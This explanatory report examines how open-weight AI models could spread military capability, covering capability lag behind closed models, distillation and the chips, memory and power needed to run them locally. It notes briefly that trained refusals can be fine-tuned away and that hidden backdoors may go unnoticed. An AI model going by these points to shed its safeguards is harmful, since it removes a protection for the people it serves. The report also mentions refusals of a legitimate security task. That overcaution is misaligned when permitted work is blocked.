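# How open-weight AI models spread military capability, and what limits their local use

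## What is released when model weights are published, and where a military runs them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained file, so that anyone, including a military, can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines. Some of the most capable models in the world are now released this way. This could spread military power, because the developer has already paid the high cost of training, and states and armed groups that could never have produced such a model can download it for free. But the download doesn't include the other things a military needs to use the model, such as chips, data, trained staff, weapons, networks and procedures. Economists call these complements, because the model is worth much more to a military that has them than to one that doesn't.

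### Parameters, training and inference

The file consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model converts its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers. The smallest building block is roughly $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. The $x$ values come from the previous layer, the $w$ and $b$ values are parameters, and $y$ passes to the next layer after one more simple operation. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions or trillions of parameters. It outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the text.

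Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The developer's computers feed in a stretch of text and check what probability $p$ the model gave to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is $-\ln p$, which is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1 and about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5. The computers work out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then move it slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. This takes a large data centre full of accelerators, which are chips designed for this arithmetic. The French company Mistral trained its latest large model on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators.

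Inference is the use of a model after training. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a user's prompt token by token. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as an army's own manuals or a few thousand translated radio intercepts. It needs far less computing than the original training. For this reason, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worried a few years ago that American limits on chip exports might hold China back less if Chinese users could start from models that American firms had already trained. American users now build on Chinese models too, since the strongest open-weight models come from China.

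### Who can see, change and withdraw a model

A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor what they ask, decide whether they may fine-tune the model, and cut them off. It can also retire the model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* recounts that Anthropic withdrew two versions of Claude in June 2026, and every application that depended on them had to switch or break. Such a withdrawal is a nuisance for a software company, but it would be more serious for a headquarters in the middle of an operation.

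Mistral makes this a selling point. It describes losing access to a model during a cyber incident as a security risk in itself, and it also objects to models refusing tasks. In one test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Mistral reports a score of 82% for Mistral Large 4 and scores near zero for two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because they refuse the task. Mistral has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the refusals fairly illustrate that a closed model's developer sets the limits on its use.

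With an open-weight model, those powers pass to whoever holds the file. Trained refusals, one kind of safeguard meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, are parameters like any others in a downloaded model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can train them away at little cost, and that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident while fine-tuning for something else. The developer can't recall the file either. That leaves the licence, which is hard to enforce against a foreign army. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used its model anyway.

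The developer does not find out where a published model is being run. Copies run on private machines, so no central source shows where open models have spread, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Download counts give only a hint, because a downloaded model may never be used. Evidence about military use therefore comes mostly from militaries that choose to disclose it, from published research, and from what investigators find afterwards.

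All this holds only under local deployment, which means the user runs the model on hardware they control. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, is also available through Amazon's cloud service, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. A ministry that rents it there still depends on a provider that can close the account.

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from a Washington think tank, argues that defence ministries should want open weights. With them, a military can keep sensitive data on its own infrastructure, adapt the model with classified material, and invite rival contractors to maintain it. The brief compares weights to the technical data needed to service an aircraft. To get such data, the US Army once turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's. CSET raises the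 opposite possibility, that armed forces will judge open models too unreliable for sensitive work and will team up with closed developers to get a say in the original training. Open weights matter more to a state or armed group that no closed developer will serve, because it cannot choose between the two as rich states can.

### What the file leaves out

Open weights are often called open source, but the two differ. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. According to its *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the aim is the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Studying a model properly requires information about its training data, which developers rarely provide. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser,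 looked at 16 notable open releases in 2026, and none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. The research institute AI2 is an exception, publishing its OLMo models with their training data and code.

A permissive licence sets out what users may do with the file but doesn't explain how the developer made it. An army with an open-weight model can run, test and retrain it, but usually can't check what data the model was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

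### Three places to run a model

The models a military can use depend on the hardware it has. The three examples below were chosen to show how much the settings differ.

The first example is a small attack drone with a camera and an edge module, a low-power computer that runs AI inside a vehicle or weapon. An operator selects a truck on the video feed, and then jamming cuts the radio link. A vision network on the module keeps finding the truck in each new frame and passes its position to the steering software. A network like this typically has millions of parameters. It does this one narrow job many times a second and cannot do language tasks such as translation.

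An intelligence officer at a brigade headquarters might have a pile of captured documents in a language nobody on the shift reads well. If the officer's workstation is air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks, it can't reach a cloud service, but a mid-sized language model running on the workstation itself would help. Meta designed Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters, for an ordinary computer with a single graphics chip, according to Arab48's *ميتا" و"إنفيديا" توسعان المنافسة في نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المفتوحة* (2026).

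Desktop computers can run increasingly large models. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta's much larger Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops. Two techniques help run models of this size. A mixture of experts uses only some of the parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all of them must still be held in memory. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat.

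The third setting is a defence ministry that wants one powerful model for thousands of staff, run on a server cluster in its own data centre. The candidates are the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters and, as compatible hardware, a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. Mozilla's configuration for serving the model calls for 64 accelerators or more. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 5.6 terabytes uncompressed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 warns in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that being able to download a model is far from being able to run it.

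A drone's vision network and a trillion-parameter language model are different things, although both are called AI and developers publish both with open weights. A detector with 10 million parameters would be 280,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. Releasing a better Kimi does not directly improve the drone. Nor does a drone hitting its target despite jamming show how useful language models are to armies. The uses of the largest models do overlap somewhat with those of detectors. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 accept images as well as text, so a ministry could use either one to look for vehicles in aerial photographs, but it would do this on servers and not in the last seconds of a drone's flight.

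### The military tasks at stake

The same confusion appears in lists of what AI might do for armed forces. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, started from a list that an earlier author had obtained from ChatGPT, which included missile guidance and swarm combat. They objected that many of the entries were uses of AI in general, not of language models. They then questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about each use and tried it on a few. Their low opinion of its reasoning carries little weight today because the version they used is old, but their sorting of tasks has held up better.

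Of the six tasks that matter most here, translation and intelligence summaries suit a language model best, because both take in text and produce text. In one trial, Copilot handled a handbook and a mission report well. It also gave different suggestions when the testers repeated a conversation on another day, which is a drawback for an organisation that relies on standard procedures.

Planning support covers drafting courses of action and playing the enemy in a wargame. It is harder to judge than translation, because nobody can mark a plan as right or wrong the way a linguist can mark a translated text. Johansson and Riihonen cite research in which language models escalated simulated conflicts, and they would keep the models as aids to human staff. They are even less enthusiastic about logistics. Language models can answer questions about supply documents and write the paperwork, but armies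 already have software for tracking stock, and the authors found it unclear whether a language model adds much to it.

Small vision networks handle target recognition on a weapon, but cyber operations call for much larger models. These operations include finding flaws in software, analysing hostile code, and writing attacks or repairs. They involve long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the rest, so they tend to benefit from the largest models a user can run.

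### Who publishes the leading models

Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had the highest score of any open-weight model on the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), about three months behind the best closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in 2025, including Alibaba with its Qwen family, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with its GLM series. They range from start-ups to some of the country's largest technology firms, so the supply would not end if one company stopped releasing its models.

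Mistral is the main European publisher of open weights. In late October it put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The strongest American models remain closed, but several American firms have returned to publishing open weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model in early December. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have released models for companies to run on their own servers (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*).

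| Model | Publisher | Total parameters | Used per token | Weights public (2026) | Source for sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | November | IT之家 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | December | Business Standard |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1 trillion | 49 billion | October | Mistral |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion | 42 billion | October | ETV Bharat |

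All four are large mixture-of-experts models, and their publishers market them mainly to programmers and businesses. An army that wants one starts with a civilian product and adapts it for military use itself.

Publishing the weights leaves three limits on local use: compute, security and upkeep. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Ergo is free to download but that Amazon has not said what hardware it needs, so a buyer can't yet price the servers. A user who can't inspect the training data may also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model also goes out of date, because the enemy changes its equipment, codes and slang while the parameters stay the same until somebody retrains them.

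## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

An army that runs an open-weight model usually gives up some ability compared with one that uses the best closed model. Analysts measure this difference as a capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model matching it.

The newest estimate, from Raschka, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed score by then was 368, from Claude Fable 5.2.

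Other models were further behind at release, Kimi K3 by 95 days and Amazon's Ergo by 175. An army that will use only American open-weight models therefore accepts a lag of about six months instead of three.

### Averages over longer periods

One model on one day is a small sample, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has averaged the lag over longer periods. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. For an October 2025 estimate, Epoch plotted score against date, with one line for the best model of any kind and another for the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

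Between January 2023 and October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch reports as around three. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Both varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024.

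In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. To test this, it recalculated its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. The leading model was not considered clearly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

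The 5% rule favours open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag rose to six months. Raschka also requires a score at least as high but still gets three months. This is partly because Raschka's figure describes one strong model soon after its release, while Epoch's average includes the weeks before an ageing open-weight model has a successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap on Epoch's index at only five points on 1 September, and notes that it resets with every release cycle.

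### Why private tests show a longer lag

All these indexes combine many tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 benchmarks separately in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* On most of them, they set thresholds at 5% intervals of the score. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

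Across about 110 measurements, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to known tests. Public questions can end up in the training data, and a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Either way, the score rises more than the model's ability does. Closed developers do this too, but *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese laboratories do it slightly more because they need to appear to be keeping up to raise money and attract users.

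The private figure may itself be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese model through another company instead of the developer's own service, and faults in that company's installation may lower the score. (An army that installs a model itself could lose performance in the same way.) Ihle and colleagues also warn that OpenAI had some access to one private maths benchmark and that another private test was partly exposed to closed developers, which would make closed models look better than they are.

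How long open-weight models took to match the reasoning advance that began with o1-preview depends on the test. R1 matched it in 4.3 months on several benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined a different set of tests and found that only a revised R1 closed the gap, after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models had still not caught up after 11 months on WeirdML, a private test of unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

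For military work, the private tests are probably the better guide, because no public benchmark includes an army's own documents and procedures. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real tasks is even longer, since the large closed developers learn from many more paying customers. Nobody has published a comparable measurement on military tasks.

### Long tasks, surrounding software and unreleased models

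Small differences in reliability grow over a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes it about 13% of the time, though the two models would score one point apart on a test made of short questions.

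METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, captures some of this by finding the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. Closed models double their task length about every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can complete one of about 7 hours.

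A 50% success rate is a low standard for a military headquarters. A reader commenting on the analysis by Ihle and colleagues cited METR's results for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. It completed 58-minute tasks half the time, but reached 80% success only on 15-minute tasks. According to Interconnects, closed models are generally more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks capture poorly.

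A good harness, the software that gives a model tools, feeds back the results and keeps track of the work during long tasks, can narrow the gap between open and closed models. In a test of command-line tasks reported by Tom's Hardware, where every model ran in the same harness, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 almost tied with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by about four points but cost more than five times as much per test. Closed developers sell their models with a polished harness, so some of the advantage users notice comes from the harness rather than the model. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of its harness, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. An army with good programmers could build its own harness and close part of the gap, but an army without them would see a larger gap than the benchmarks show.

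Laboratories also have models they haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos had been ready for about 114 days when the company released Fable 5. Published lags are measured from public release, so they leave out these months. A state that could use a laboratory's unreleased models would be further ahead of open-weight users than the figures above suggest.

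Open-weight developers also delay releasing their models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), reporting on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, notes that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally lengthened, increasingly for commercial reasons. Estimates of the gap that count up to the day the weights are published already include this wait.

Some recent comparisons show a wider gap than Raschka's. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In September, the best open-weight model had been three points behind the leader. The gap grew partly because closed models improved and partly because Artificial Analysis revised the index to include tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as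 one for how often a model makes things up. The Progress Index that Raschka used avoids this problem when comparing models over time. Both indexes rank the largest open-weight models, and those small enough to run on a single graphics card trail by more.

### How distillation keeps the lag short

The lag is surprisingly short given how much more the closed developers spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller developers can copy published ideas and hire people who know how the leaders work, but Epoch considers distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, the most compelling explanation.

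To distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a weaker one (the student), a developer sends the teacher many prompts and stores its answers, along with its reasoning if possible. The developer then trains the student on this text as on any other, so that it learns to give a high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion tokens, whereas training a large model from scratch takes trillions.

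Epoch's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Small distilled models also lose much of the original model's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smallest model came closer to R1 on a set of standard maths problems, scoring 83.9% against 97.3%, so distillation can preserve a narrow skill even when broader knowledge is lost. Distillation also can't fully replace training by trial and error, which models need to reason well across many kinds of task.

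Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By the autumn, Anthropic had accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said that Alibaba had made Claude write out its reasoning and had trained three versions of Qwen on the results. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

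A test of that denial is now under way. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude's outputs, their next models should fall further behind. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, with tighter American rules on renting chips also contributing. Before the new measures, Interconnects expected changes in distillation to make little difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question, because its weights came out only three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

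### What a lag of months means for armed forces

A four-month lag is small compared with military procurement, which often takes years. Suppose a ministry chooses a model two years before the system that contains it enters service. The best closed model would be two years old by the time troops start using it, and an open-weight model with a four-month lag would be equivalent to a closed model two years and four months old. The ministry would gain much more from being able to replace the model every few months than from choosing a closed one. The lag matters more against an opponent that rents a closed model as a service and gets each new version soon after its release.

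For many tasks, an army doesn't need the best model, so the lag matters little once open-weight models are good enough. According to RedMonk's analysis, as @IT reports it, closed models became good enough for practical work in November 2025, and open-weight models reached that standard between April and July 2026. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reported in July that open-weight models were at or near parity in general knowledge and following instructions, which cover much of what a staff officer would ask of them. Closed models still led in reasoning, in finding details in very long documents, and in complex tasks with many steps.

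A short lag can matter a great deal when only the newest models can do something and doing it first is decisive. For example, a new closed model might find a kind of flaw in air-defence software that earlier models always missed. Until open-weight models caught up, only the side with the closed model could search the other's systems for such flaws and repair its own. The other side would get the same ability a few months later, but by then its radars may already have failed in a war. The lag in cyber operations is also longer than the general average, at 6 to 7 months according to the October 2026 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

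Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap repeatedly reopens when a closed laboratory makes a new kind of advance, then closes as others work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of reliable AI agents. By their measure, the time to catch up has roughly halved with each of three such advances. Three advances are little evidence on which to plan a defence, and a fourth could be harder to copy if its developer keeps the model and its outputs from the public.

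## The memory, chips and power that local models need

An army must be able to run the largest open-weight models to stay within a few months of the best closed ones. Whether it can depends mainly on how much memory its accelerators have and how fast they can read it.

### Two rules for memory and speed

The first rule gives the memory a model needs:

$$\text{memory (GB)} \approx \frac{\text{parameters (billions)} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8} + \text{working memory}$$

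The memory that a model's parameters take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, and 15 GB at 4 bits. Real installations need somewhat more. For a model with 123 billion parameters, Mistral (2024) listed about 297 GB at 16 bits and 75 GB at 4 bits, roughly a fifth more than the parameters alone.

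A model's working memory stores two lists of numbers per layer for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. In a model with 64 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and two bytes per number, each token takes up $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \approx 262{,}000$ bytes, so a 30,000-token report needs about 8 GB. Ten officers working on ten such reports at once need about 80 GB of working memory, although they all share one copy of the parameters.

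The second rule limits speed. For each token, the accelerator has to read every parameter the model uses out of memory. With a single user, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. It limits a model's speed when the chip has to read the whole model to generate each token. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, reads about 1,790 GB per second, so it can run a 15 GB model this way at no more than about 119 tokens per second. An ordinary desktop reads perhaps 90 GB per second from its main memory, which would limit the same model to about six tokens per second.

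Quantisation helps with memory and speed, because the accelerator has fewer bytes to store and read. A mixture of experts helps only with speed. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and picks 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI. It uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so at 4 bits each it reads about 52 GB per token instead of 1,400 GB. But the next token may need different experts, so the accelerator needs quick access to all 1,400 GB. If a user kept the parameters on a solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token could take over seven seconds, and a 1,000-token answer about two hours.

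The speed rule gives only a maximum, and large models run far below it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models on servers, reports that Kimi K3 wrote 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. The rule gives a maximum of around 2,460 for those chips. Much of the time is spent on communication, because the chips split each of Kimi K3's 93 layers between them and must exchange results before they start the next one.

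Software can recover some of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. This raised Kimi K3's speed to 370 tokens per second. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. Kimi K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on code and 2.6 on creative writing.

### What quantisation costs in quality

According to Nvidia, its 4-bit format has only eight values from zero upwards: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover the real range of the parameters, the file stores a multiplier for each small block of them. Suppose a block contains 0.6, 0.03 and 0.02. With a multiplier of 0.1, the format stores 0.6 exactly, as 6 times 0.1, but rounds 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.02 to zero. One unusually large parameter can therefore cause smaller ones in its block to be stored as zero.

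Developers limit the loss of accuracy by compressing only the parts of a model that tolerate it. When Nvidia quantised its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, it stored most of the experts at 4 bits but kept the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones, at 16 bits. This shrank the file from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, an average of about 5 bits per parameter, and the compressed model matched the original's accuracy on nearly every benchmark. Nvidia sells chips with special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

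Other measurements found small losses on particular kinds of input. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3, a model from 2025, did slightly worse on image tests, according to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, probably because its makers had used mainly text to choose the multipliers. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the 4-bit version mainly for texts under about 64,000 tokens and the 8-bit version for longer ones. An intelligence staff that works with aerial photographs and long reports should test a compressed model on both before relying on it.

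Kimi K3 avoids much of this problem because Moonshot simulated 4-bit parameters during the later stages of training, which let the model adjust to them. Moonshot publishes the model in this 4-bit form. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the file size as 1.56 terabytes, and the same for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. (The 5.6-terabyte figure for K3.1 Pro is for 16 bits per parameter.) Makers of smaller models now commonly supply 4-bit versions too (Classmethod, 2026), so an army rarely has to compress a model itself.

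Users largely have to guess how well a model will work when it is compressed below 4 bits. Unsloth, a company that compresses open-weight models, offers Mistral Large 4 in a 1-bit version of 233 GB and 2-bit versions of 302 to 378 GB. These would fit on an Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, but Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, found no public measurement of how much the compression reduces quality.

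### A 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card

At 4 bits, a model of about 30 billion parameters takes 15 to 18 GB, which leaves the RTX 5090 about 14 GB for working memory. With the 64-layer model above, that holds about 50,000 tokens, or around 37,000 English words, for one user. At 8 bits, the parameters alone would take 30 GB and leave almost no room for text.

In August 2025, the card cost under $2,500, and Epoch AI found that it could run models as capable as the best open or closed ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 on its release in December 2024, nearly eight months earlier. GPT-5, one of the best closed models, scored 69 in August 2025.

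Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. In Epoch's data, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But GPT-4 rated slightly higher on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. LMArena voters may reward style as well as substance, but a buyer who looked only at the science test would have expected Phi-4 to do much better than GPT-4.

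Small models have improved a good deal since. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight models that run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The top index score rose from 33 in October 2025 to at least 46 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, one of the models that scored 46, takes about 14 GB at 4 bits, so it would also fit on the gaming card. A score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20, so the index doesn't support Hugging Face's description of the two-year trend as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. The scores also can't update Epoch's estimate of the lag without a comparison with closed models on the same tests.

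Osman (2026), whose company sells software for local AI, forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. The forecast fits a published trend: the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves every three and a half months. At that rate, shrinking from 744 billion to 30 billion would take about 4.6 halvings, or 16 months. But the trend comes from basic tests of knowledge, maths and coding, run on models before the extra training that makes them useful assistants, and it may not hold for long tasks with many steps. Qwen3.6 27B already beats a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on some coding tests, but the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

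### Mistral Large 4 on four accelerators

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The memory rule gives 525 GB at 4 bits, but the actual file is about 610 GB because it includes the multipliers and some parts at higher precision. Lautier reports that Mistral calls for four Nvidia B200 or B300 accelerators. Four B200s have about 720 GB in total, which leaves roughly 110 GB for working memory. Mistral advertises that the model can handle a million tokens of text at once, but several users with very long documents could quickly fill the working memory.

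AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed $40,000 each, four chips would cost $160,000, not counting the rest of the server. Together the four chips draw about 4 kilowatts at full load, and the whole server draws perhaps 7 kilowatts.

### Kimi K3 on eight accelerators or more

Kimi K3 should need 1,400 GB at 4 bits under the memory rule, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured its files at 1,561 GB. Eight Nvidia B200s have about 1,440 GB, so users of that chip need 16. Eight B300s have a little over 2,000 GB, and the vLLM project says the model barely fits. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips also work, so Nvidia is not the only possible supplier.

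Older chips can also run Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but it takes more of them. The vLLM project has verified the model on two H200 servers, which normally have 16 chips in total, while Nvidia's layout uses 32 H200s. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, a chip from 2022 that vLLM did not list as suitable. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started, and it answered questions, used tools and read an image. But Hyperstack rents out such chips, and one successful session doesn't show that the setup could handle many users.

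Thirty-two of the older H100 chips use much more electricity than eight B300s. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so four servers need about 41 kilowatts, compared with about 14 for one server of eight B300s.

| | 30-billion-parameter model | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 4 bits, by the rule | 15 GB | 525 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Accelerators for one copy | 1 RTX 5090 | 4 B200 or B300 | 8 B300 |
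| Price of the chips | under $2,500 (August 2025) | about $160,000 | about $320,000 |
| Power at full load | 0.6 kW for the card | about 7 kW | about 14 kW |

The prices for the two larger models assume $40,000 per chip. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, lists rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per B300 per hour. Renting eight for a year would cost $158,000 to $210,000.

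An army may not need a model as large as these two. In the October comparison that Tom's Hardware reported, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42, two points below Kimi K3 and four above a preview of Mistral Large 4. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it needs about 160 GB of memory, or 190 GB with a margin, which a single B300 could hold.

### Serving thousands of users or agents

An accelerator with one user spends most of its time reading parameters. If 64 people use it at once, it can read each parameter once and apply it to all their texts, so each token takes much less of its time. The saving is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because different texts use different experts. If Kimi K3 picked its experts at random, 64 tokens would use about 68% of them. The chips would then read about 38 times as many experts as they would for one token, while producing 64 times as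 many tokens.

Each user also gets slower answers as the number of users grows. SemiAnalysis measured this for Kimi K3 on B300s with a workload of coding agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. One chip processed a total of 7,855 tokens per second when each user got 30 tokens per second, 4,051 when each got 100, and 2,027 when each got 200.

These totals include the text the model reads, and agents read far more than they write. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user. If one token in 20 is newly written, a server with eight B300s could keep about 49 agents working at the same time. A thousand agents would need 21 such servers, which together have 168 chips and draw almost 300 kilowatts.

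A thousand staff officers need much less, because people stop to read, think and go to meetings. If each of them keeps the model busy for three minutes in an hour, only about 50 are using it at any moment, and one server is nearly enough. A ministry can therefore run an assistant for its staff on a few servers, but it needs a data centre to run thousands of agents that search enemy networks for weaknesses around the clock. According to the hosting company Northflank, eight accelerators are enough to run Kimi K3, and the recommended 64 or more are meant for regular service.

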